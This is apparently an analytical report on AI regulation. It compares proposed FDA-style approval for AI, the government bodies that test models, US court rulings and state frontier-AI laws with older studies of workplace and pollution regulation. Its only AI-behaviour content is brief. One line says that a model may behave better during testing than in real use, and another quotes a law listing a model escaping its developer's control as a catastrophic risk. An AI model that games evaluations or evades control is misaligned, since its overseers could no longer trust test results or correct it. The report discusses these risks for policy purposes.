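Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objection concerns uncertainty. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate from a large trial roughly how often it happens. Experts can name some AI risks but can't give them a probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined yet. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, covers mainly the dangers that the testers have thought of. Similarly, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but none of the scenarios included a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

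AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks don't. A failed drug normally goes unsold and harms nobody. A thief could copy the weights of an unreleased AI model and use it anywhere, so an approval required only before release might come too late. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run or for operating a big data centre. A developer might respond by moving to a country with weaker rules, and its models could still affect people in the country it left. This makes international agreement more important for AI than for medicines.

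Agencies also need staff to check that companies comply. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the follow-up studies they owe on approved drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed 26 of them five years later.

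Approval is more practical because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide and only a few companies can afford it. If that remains true, a regulator could keep track of them all. But cheaper training methods would allow more developers in, and modifying an existing model costs much less than building one.

Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for approval regulation might not exist yet, but did not rule it out for later. The FDA started with weaker powers and learned from using them as statistics and pharmacology advanced. Reporting duties and better testing could similarly prepare the way for approval regulation of AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that, under this gradual approach, the worst harms might happen before the regulator has learned enough, and might be hard to reverse.

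### The bodies that now oversee or test AI

None of the six governments has an AI agency that resembles the FDA. Several of their AI bodies only test models and give advice, and have no legal power over developers.

| Body | Legal basis | Power over developers | Who controls its leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Executive decision, no statute of its own | None; companies take part voluntarily | The Commerce Department and the White House |
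| EU: AI Office | European Commission decision and the EU's AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | The European Commission |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Executive decision, no statute of its own | None; companies take part voluntarily | The government department for science and technology |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Executive decision; housed in a public information-technology agency | None | The host agency, under the industry ministry |
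| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | The AI Basic Act; housed in a state-funded research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the Act | The host institute, under the science ministry |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Party and state decisions, with powers under internet and AI rules | Can require a filing before public launch and order a service to stop | The Communist Party leadership |

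None of these bodies is independent in the way that many central banks are, since each sits inside a ministry, a larger public body or a party hierarchy. They differ more in their legal powers. The EU's office and the Cyberspace Administration of China can compel companies to act. China also has a separate AI safety institute, which lacks that power.

The American and British bodies are the easiest to compare on capacity, because they do similar work and neither can force a company to cooperate. The British institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would give the American centre about 30 people.

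CAISSI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until autumn 2026. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, while Transformer describes British funding as almost six times as large. The two figures are nearly consistent because Transformer also counts part of a loan that brings the American total to about $15 million.

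The think tank IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration had assigned to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP wants a larger centre, so its estimate is partly advocacy, but it based the staffing on comparable organisations, including the British institute.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, would fill in. By November the centre still had no permanent director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White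 House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, critics fear that the move will let politics affect the centre's findings, while others argue that it could bring the centre more attention and money.

Carpenter's theory suggests that losing publicity may matter as much as losing independence. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The ban may not have been complete, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of a Chinese model released that month. The British institute also keeps much of its work private, but it published its findings on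 Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute appears to have more influence within its government than the American centre has in its own, though it has no more legal power. Publishing can't fully explain this difference, because the institute also has far more money and closer links to the prime minister's office.

### What the Supreme Court has changed

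Two recent rulings limit how much autonomy Congress can give an American agency. For forty years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

Suppose Congress let an agency block any AI model that posed "a serious risk to public safety". Under the old approach, the agency could have chosen among the reasonable meanings of that phrase. Now a judge would choose the best meaning, perhaps after the agency had spent a year building tests around a different one. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorising the agency to define the term. Courts also still give weight to an agency's factual findings, such as how well a model can break into a computer network.

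The other ruling concerned agencies' independence from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and a statute allowed the president to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf.

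The majority saw this as a gain for democratic control. It argued that officials protected from the president often become more obedient to Congress rather than more neutral and expert. Fukuyama's curve is consistent with that concern, because an agency beyond political control can also govern badly. The Brazilian results support independence, but they reflect officials' opinions in a very different political system and may not apply to the United States.

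The ruling's reach is uncertain. The Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that its language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for civil service protections. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is different. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that on the same day the Court declined to let Trump remove one of the bank's governors. The possible exception rests on the bank's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, so a new AI commission would struggle to claim it.

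The ruling changed little for CAISSI, whose director already had no protection from removal, but it matters more for whatever Congress creates next. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could secure the centre's duties and make it harder to abolish. Congress might also be able to protect the director of a body that only tests models and publishes the results, because the Court suggested that the president's removal power need not cover an agency with no executive power. If Congress also let that body block a model's release, the body would almost certainly be exercising executive power, and the president could then fire its director at will.

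## What past comparisons show about style, strictness and results

Workplace safety and pollution control have decades of records that AI regulation lacks. Researchers have used these records to study whether a country's regulatory style affects how strict its rules are and how well they protect people. They have found that countries differ greatly in how officials write rules and deal with companies that break them. Differences in strictness are smaller and less consistent, and outcomes such as injuries and emissions are the hardest to compare.

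### Factory safety in Sweden and the United States

Steven Kelman's *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981) compared the two countries' workplace safety agencies and found that they made quite similar decisions about rules. Both tended to choose the more protective options. One might have expected much stricter rules in Sweden, which in the 1970s had powerful unions and a long history of Social Democratic government. Kelman attributed the similarity partly to the health and safety professionals on both staffs, who shared a commitment to protecting workers.

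The American agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), punished violations far more readily than its Swedish counterpart and controlled its own inspectors much more tightly. Lawyers and courts were heavily involved in writing and enforcing the American rules but had almost no role in Sweden.

Swedish employers still faced pressure from inside the factory. Kleinman (1984), in *Occupational Health and Safety*, explained that Swedish law set a framework and left the details to collective bargaining. Employers had more freedom than American ones in how they met a standard, but they needed agreement from the plant's safety committee or the workers' safety delegates. Swedish inspectors could rely on persuasion because people in the plant were checking too. A country that copied Sweden's friendly style of inspection without its safety delegates might get a different result.

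### Pollution in Britain and the United States

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, compared British and American environmental regulation in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986). British pollution inspectors negotiated with each company over what it could practicably do, and they rarely prosecuted. American agencies applied detailed rules, and both companies and environmental groups challenged the rules in court. Vogel concluded that the American approach had caused much more conflict without clearly doing more for the environment.

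Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, took Vogel's book as evidence that American regulation was more adversarial and far more stringent than western Europe's. Stricter laws can still produce similar results, because companies and agencies may miss or delay ambitious targets. In *Regulation at Home and Abroad* (2002), Vogel summarized several studies from the 1980s as finding that Americans had roughly the same consumer and environmental protection as people in other rich countries but paid more for it.

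Environmental results are hard to attribute to regulators, however. Wind carried some of Britain's sulphur pollution to Scandinavia, for example, so Britain's air was cleaner than its power stations' emissions would suggest. Industries, weather and the starting level of pollution also differ between countries.

### One company, several regulators

A multinational company that does the same work in two countries allows a closer comparison. *Regulatory Encounters* (Kagan and Axelrad, 2000) collects ten such case studies, nine of which each cover a single company and one of which covers several chemical firms. The researchers interviewed managers and lawyers and, where they could, examined permits, personnel files and litigation records. They compared the United States with Canada, Japan, the European Union and several European countries.

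The most extreme case involved a waste company that wanted to open landfills. In California it needed permits or agreements from sixteen agencies, fought three long lawsuits and spent $15 million on legal services. In Pennsylvania, where one state agency coordinated the process, it spent $1.45 million. Its legal costs were about $137,000 in England and less than $50,000 in the Netherlands.

The company did have to install a thicker liner at both American sites than at its British one, and California also extracted much larger payments for environmental amenities. But Pennsylvania secured its liner without a lawsuit and for about a tenth of California's legal costs, so the additional litigation wasn't necessary for that protection.

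Regulators can make almost the same demands through different processes, as they did at Ford's car factories in New Jersey and Cologne. Regulators in both places required similar equipment to capture paint fumes, although the American limits were slightly stricter. The New Jersey permit set hourly, daily and annual limits for each step of the painting and required quarterly reports on daily use of coatings. The Cologne permit basically set one annual limit and required a performance test every three years once the equipment was working.

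A less strict law can be more burdensome in practice. Canadian law gives employees more protection against arbitrary dismissal than American law does. Yet the drug company in one case study found it slower and more expensive to dismiss someone in the United States, because the rules were more complicated and a lawsuit was more likely and more threatening.

In most of the cases, the additional American legal costs did not give the public demonstrably better protection. A Japanese maker of metal parts had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in hazardous waste fines in the United States but had never paid an environmental fine in Japan. Its shop-floor practices in Japan were at least as good as those in its American plants. But the Japanese plant was very profitable, and its export customers sent questionnaires about its environmental record, while the American plants barely made money. The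 researchers thought style had an effect of its own, but they couldn't separate it cleanly from these advantages.

Kagan also cited work by Richard Wokutch on injuries in the car industry. Japanese inspectors issued far fewer citations and fines than OSHA, yet Japanese carmakers had better safety records at home than in their American factories. Among small parts suppliers, American companies had better records than Japanese ones. Cooperation may therefore work best with large companies that have safety staff and a reputation to protect.

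Kagan and Axelrad relied on whichever companies would talk to them. Some managers suggested the topic themselves and may have picked one where American regulation was especially troublesome. The researchers had also promised confidentiality, so they could not ask many of the regulators for their accounts. Still, chemical companies preferred the American system for screening new substances to those in Europe and Japan, which suggests that the managers did not simply dislike American regulation.

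One chemical firm, cited in Vogel's review, estimated that registering the same family of chemicals cost it $102,000 in the United States, $680,000 in Japan and $8 million in Europe. Much of the difference probably comes from stringency. Europe required testing of every new chemical before sale, while the American agency required extensive toxicity tests only for the quarter of submissions it considered a substantial risk. But Kagan also pointed out that a single office in Washington, staffed with scientific experts, made the American decisions, and that companies seldom sued because a lawsuit would only delay their product. He found the same pattern in the licensing of biological medicines and the regulation of railway tank cars. Fragmented authority seems to explain much of what people call the American style, and Congress can sometimes avoid that fragmentation by putting one office in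 charge.

### Did Europe become stricter than America?

Vogel later argued that Europe had generally replaced the United States as the stricter regulator. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a Regulatory Review essay about his book of the same name, he wrote that American health, safety and environmental rules were usually stricter than Europe's between 1960 and 1990. His examples include rules on car emissions, ozone-damaging chemicals and new drug approvals. After about 1990, Europe was more often stricter, as with hormones in beef, genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and climate change. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), he called the United States a "regulatory laggard".

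Vogel gave three reasons. First, European voters became more alarmed about new risks, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had. Second, Republicans in Congress turned against environmental regulation in the 1990s, but many conservative politicians in Europe continued to support it. Third, American agencies increasingly had to justify rules through formal risk assessment, while Europeans, after several failures to act in time, gave more weight to the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product before they have full proof of harm.

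If Vogel is right that American rules stopped being the stricter ones, an adversarial style does not by itself make rules strict. American regulation was adversarial before 1990, and Kagan and Axelrad found that it still was in the 1990s, so its style can't explain the change.

### The random sample

Vogel chose his cases himself, and other researchers doubted that they were typical. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem by drawing cases at random. They combined every list of risks they could find in the research literature and removed duplicates, which left 2,878 risks, from workplace accidents to pesticides. They drew 100 of these and compared the American and European rules on each for every year from 1970 to 2004.

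Each risk scored +1 for a year when the European rules were stricter, −1 when the American rules were stricter, and 0 when they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Two members of the team scored all the risks separately and then resolved their disagreements. They also rated their confidence in each score, so that doubtful judgments could count for less.

Over the whole period the average was +0.04 with the confidence ratings and −0.02 without them. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved towards stricter European rules by 0.06 with the ratings and by 0.12 without. A risk that switches completely from stricter American rules to stricter European ones adds 2 points to the total, so the average would shift by 0.06 if 3 of the 100 risks switched and the rest stayed the same.

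| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Repeated changes or another complex pattern | 12 |

Europe became stricter relative to the United States on 21 risks, but only five of these shifts were complete reversals of the kind Vogel described, in which Europe went from being less strict to being stricter. In the others, Europe either caught up with the United States or moved ahead from an equal start. Hammitt and colleagues therefore found weak support for Vogel's claim about the direction of change, but much less change than his examples suggest.

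Their method probably understates the differences. They found no rules for 12 of the 33 risks they counted as equal, and they usually recorded a tie when the two sides used methods that were hard to compare, such as a tax and a ban. They could also have exaggerated the shift, because older European rules were harder for an American team to find than recent ones. The two scorers disagreed by an average of 0.10 about which side was stricter overall, more than the 0.06 shift, but each separately found a slight move towards Europe after about 1990.

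The scores cover only written rules. Two countries with the same limit would score as equally strict even if one inspected every year and the other never did. This matters because enforcement can differ widely under similar rules, as Kelman found in his comparison.

### Why the two methods disagree

Vogel and his critics mostly agree about individual cases. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) compared his book with their own, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which combined the random sample with a dozen detailed case studies. Both books found Europe stricter than the United States since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. Their findings differed on only one shared case, mad cow disease, where Wiener and colleagues thought American rules were stricter.

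The disagreement comes mainly from how each side chose its cases. People notice differences in rules when they cause disputes, as when the United States took Europe to the World Trade Organization over hormones in beef. Risks that are regulated the same way in both places don't lead to trade cases, so a list of well-known disputes will contain too many differences. A random sample avoids this problem but counts every risk equally. The sample had eight recreational risks and one global one, although a single global risk may matter more than all eight combined.

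Vogel replied, according to Wiener and colleagues, that he meant to cover only important health, safety and environmental risks caused largely by business. This excluded terrorism, on which American policy was highly precautionary, and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood, on which American restrictions were very strict. His critics answered that hospitals and blood banks are businesses too. In a preliminary count, they found at least 80 risks in their sample that businesses cause, directly or indirectly. These included all five complete reversals, so Vogel's pattern still described only about 6 per cent of them.

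Vogel also suggested that the shift would look larger if important risks were given more weight. Wiener and colleagues replied that tobacco and fine particles in the air are among the deadliest risks in either book, and that the United States had been stricter on both since 1990. The annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre in the United States from 1997 and 25 in Europe from 2015 (Wiener 2014, *Risk Policy*). Europe's policies had favoured diesel cars partly to reduce carbon dioxide, so caution about climate change made air pollution worse.

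This answers Vogel if importance means the number of deaths. But he also judged importance by political salience and cost, and neither side has reweighted the whole sample by any of these measures. The random sample is better evidence about regulation in general, while Vogel's cases are better evidence about the controversies that occupied politicians. An estimate of the average rule can't settle what will happen to a politically prominent technology such as AI.

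The critics have a stronger objection to one of the causes Vogel gave for the supposed reversal, stricter tests for new rules. American presidents began requiring cost-benefit analysis at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted it from 2001. On that timing, the tests should have held back American rules before the supposed reversal and European rules after it. Vogel added differences between the party systems to his explanation after criticism from Wiener and the political scientist Daniel Kelemen.

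### Is Europe becoming more American?

Kelemen argued in *Eurolegalism* (2011) that informal understandings between officials and local companies work badly in a single European market, because foreign competitors are not part of them and have little reason to trust them. The EU also has few officials of its own to enforce its laws. For both reasons, he argued, EU lawmakers write detailed rules and give companies and citizens rights they can enforce in court. Kelemen traced this development in securities regulation, competition law and disability rights. Like Kagan, he expected the European version to stay milder than the American one.

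Some evidence from companies fits Kelemen's claim. Kagan reported that European executives had begun to complain of more formal and complicated procedures as authority moved to Brussels. But detailed rules can increase paperwork without increasing lawsuits, which would be bureaucratic rather than adversarial legalism. Supporting Kelemen's claim requires evidence that the EU has created new rights and that people use them.

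Jonathan Wiener, a Duke law professor who co-wrote the random-sample study, argues that Europe and the United States have borrowed from each other, which he calls "hybridization" (*Whose Precaution After All?*, 2003). Europe took up emissions trading and public registers of pollution after the United States had used them, and later adopted American-style impact assessment. American agencies experimented with negotiated rules and with environmental agreements modelled on Dutch ones. In Wiener's view, the two systems also became more alike in enforcement, as Europe grew more legalistic and the United States more cooperative.

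Hybridization is harder to test than Kelemen's claim, because almost any mix of similarities and differences is consistent with it. But it exposes a problem with comparing countries. If Europe copies an American rule, the two are no longer independent examples, and their similar results may reflect the copying more than their regulatory styles.

### Applying the comparisons to AI

The evidence on process is the most useful for AI because it is fairly consistent across industries. If American states, federal agencies and courts all have authority over the same model, developers will probably face higher legal costs, more record-keeping and less certainty than they would elsewhere. California's landfill is a reasonable guide to how that would work. If Congress instead put one expert office in charge of model releases, the process could look more like American chemical screening, where companies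 rarely sued. For that to happen, the office would also need some power that gave companies a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Style is a poor guide to how strict AI rules will be. Sweden and the United States wrote similar safety rules in very different ways, and the random sample showed no consistent difference between American and European strictness. The only reliable way to judge strictness is to compare the AI rules themselves, as Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein have done for the EU and the United States. The comparison should include ordinary duties on companies as well as the most heavily lobbied provisions, or it will have the same problem as comparisons of hand-picked cases.

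Outcomes are the hardest to predict. The studies give some reason to think that cooperation can protect people as effectively as punishment, at least when companies are large and care about their reputation. Most frontier developers fit that description, as the big mining companies in Montana did. But the Swedish factories had safety delegates on the shop floor, and the Japanese metal company had customers asking about its waste. People outside an AI company usually can't see how it trains or tests a model.

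Regulators can also count factory injuries every year and see whether a policy is working. The worst AI accidents may be so rare that a country with poor oversight goes years without one, and its record would then look as good as that of a country with excellent oversight.

Companies may also reduce the differences between countries. A pollution consultant told Kagan's team that probably 75 per cent of big American firms required their foreign subsidiaries to match the environmental performance of their American operations, whatever the local law. If an AI developer builds a model to meet the strictest country's rules and sells that same model everywhere, people in countries with weak rules will get much of the same protection.

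## The United States: lawsuits, state laws and a divided Congress

No federal statute yet governs frontier AI in the United States. Three state legislatures have passed safety laws for it, the federal government has challenged a fourth state's AI law in court, and families have sued chatbot companies under ordinary injury law. Authority is scattered, as it was at Oakland, and much of the argument takes place in court. But the new state laws give private citizens fewer rights to sue than Kagan's account of American legislators suggests.

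### Three states, one template

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required independent audits of the largest models and a way to shut them down. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes the bill's duties as the most sweeping any state had attempted for frontier AI. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

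The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of several listed things, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

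When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, along with reports of critical safety incidents. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised totals once a year.

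California's law mainly makes a developer's own promises binding. The state leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, and it does not test the models or approve their release. A developer that breaks its framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, but only if the attorney general sues and wins. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, one penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's sales.

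Private citizens can't sue for these penalties, but employees who handle safety risks can sue the company if it punishes them for giving a warning. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The legislature used private lawsuits to help get information out of the companies and left an elected official to enforce the safety duties.

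New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists an outside review of each company's safety plan among the original requirements. The final version follows California's law more closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. This adds an element of bureaucratic legalism, because the office can fill in details that the California law leaves to developers.

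Illinois included an outside audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. New York had dropped its version after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

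As worded before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. Auditors can read the unredacted safety documents, and the developer must publish the audit report with sensitive passages removed. But auditors mainly check whether the developer has followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules, so a developer with undemanding safety thresholds could pass.

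| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
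| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The three laws are similar because Illinois and New York largely copied California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template of definitions, thresholds and duties, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". OpenAI has endorsed the approach under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer can prepare much the same documents for all three states, which is easier than satisfying sixteen agencies, as the waste company had to do in California.

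State laws may still diverge. New York's office can add its own rules, and Connecticut has included frontier models in a broader AI law. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other bill creates a public registry of AI auditors. Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend new safety measures, which Mills expects to include outside evaluators and wider incident reporting.

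Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a substitute for federal action. He told reporters that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Some in Washington had instead been trying to stop the states from acting.

### The fight over pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators from both parties opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates senators' support for state regulation, because some had been negotiating a five-year version until shortly before the vote. After those talks failed, even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz,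 voted to remove it.

President Trump then turned to the courts, since a president can't repeal a state law by executive order but can decide which lawsuits the Justice Department brings. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026. In its memo setting up the task force, the Justice Department made such suits the task force's "sole responsibility" and complained of a patchwork of 50 different regimes. That complaint applies less to the three frontier laws, which are very similar, than to state AI laws in general.

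A 2024 Colorado law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law before it took effect on 30 June. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, among other constitutional rights. Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation.

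The federal government argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in results between racial groups or sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department (2026) said in its announcement that such laws threatened national and economic security.

No judge ruled on these arguments that spring. Within days xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause, because state legislators might soon replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protects companies from penalties until 14 days after the court decides whether to block the law. Colorado then passed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which omits many of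 the disputed provisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the replacement law, and that xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask for an injunction. Enforcement would then wait until two weeks after the judge's decision. At an October hearing, business groups asked the attorney general to revisit the draft rules and complained that they had too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well, according to its article *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

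The lawsuit was not the only cause of the change. Colorado legislators had already postponed the law once, and the governor disliked it enough to support the federal moratorium. Still, the suit made delay almost automatic, even though no court had found any part of the law unconstitutional. Opponents of the Oakland dredging won delays in much the same way.

A lawsuit doesn't always stop a state law from taking effect. In July 2026 xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused, and later denied an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue. The ban took effect on schedule, and xAI has appealed.

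### A lawsuit over a teenager's death

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented or imitated characters. No American statute specifically required such a company to protect children from emotional dependence on its chatbots. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida, along with its two founders and Google, which had ties to the start-up.

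Her lawyers relied mainly on product liability law. They argued that the service's design was dangerous for children and that the company had failed to warn parents. This turned an open question about AI policy into a familiar one for courts, which have long decided whether a car or a power tool has an unsafe design.

The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as free speech, a defense that might have ended the case if the judge had accepted it at the outset. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the product claims continue where they concerned the app's design, and kept Google in the case. The ruling exposed the companies to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath.

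In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. It limited their daily chat time until then. The company had already introduced a separate model for teenagers after the lawsuit began, but the new policy barred them from the kind of conversation at the centre of Garcia's complaint.

On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Associated Press (2026) found no specific terms in the court filings.

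Garcia's case lasted less than fifteen months and preceded a major change in the product. But the suit was only one source of pressure on the company. The FTC had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies in September 2025, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and senators had just proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The company might have changed its policy without the lawsuit, though Garcia's public campaign helped bring about these other pressures.

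Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Another judge can reach a different conclusion about whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Families with similar claims have a useful example, but other chatbot companies still have no definite rule to follow.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

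Agencies can also apply old laws to AI, such as the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that the FTC enforces. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

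The FTC can issue a subpoena even if no injured person is willing to sue. If California requires a company to publish a safety framework, the FTC can subpoena the company's internal records and compare them with the framework. A serious mismatch might count as deception under federal law, even if the California attorney general has not acted.

The commission's general powers make it a poor substitute for a specialist AI regulator. If a company were honest about a dangerous model, the FTC would have to argue that selling it was unfair, which is harder than showing that a statement was false. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also fire the commissioners at will, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether an investigation reflects the evidence or the president's priorities. Anthropic has said the probe could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

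### What Congress has considered

Two federal proposals from 2026 would replace part of this system. One is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. The draft appeared days after Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

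The draft borrows heavily from the state laws it would override. It uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and California's definition of catastrophic risk, and it would require similar public frameworks. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", with federal standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers that state attorneys general could enforce. Penalties could reach $1 million per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, whereas it might cost $1 million under California's law if a court treated it as a single violation.

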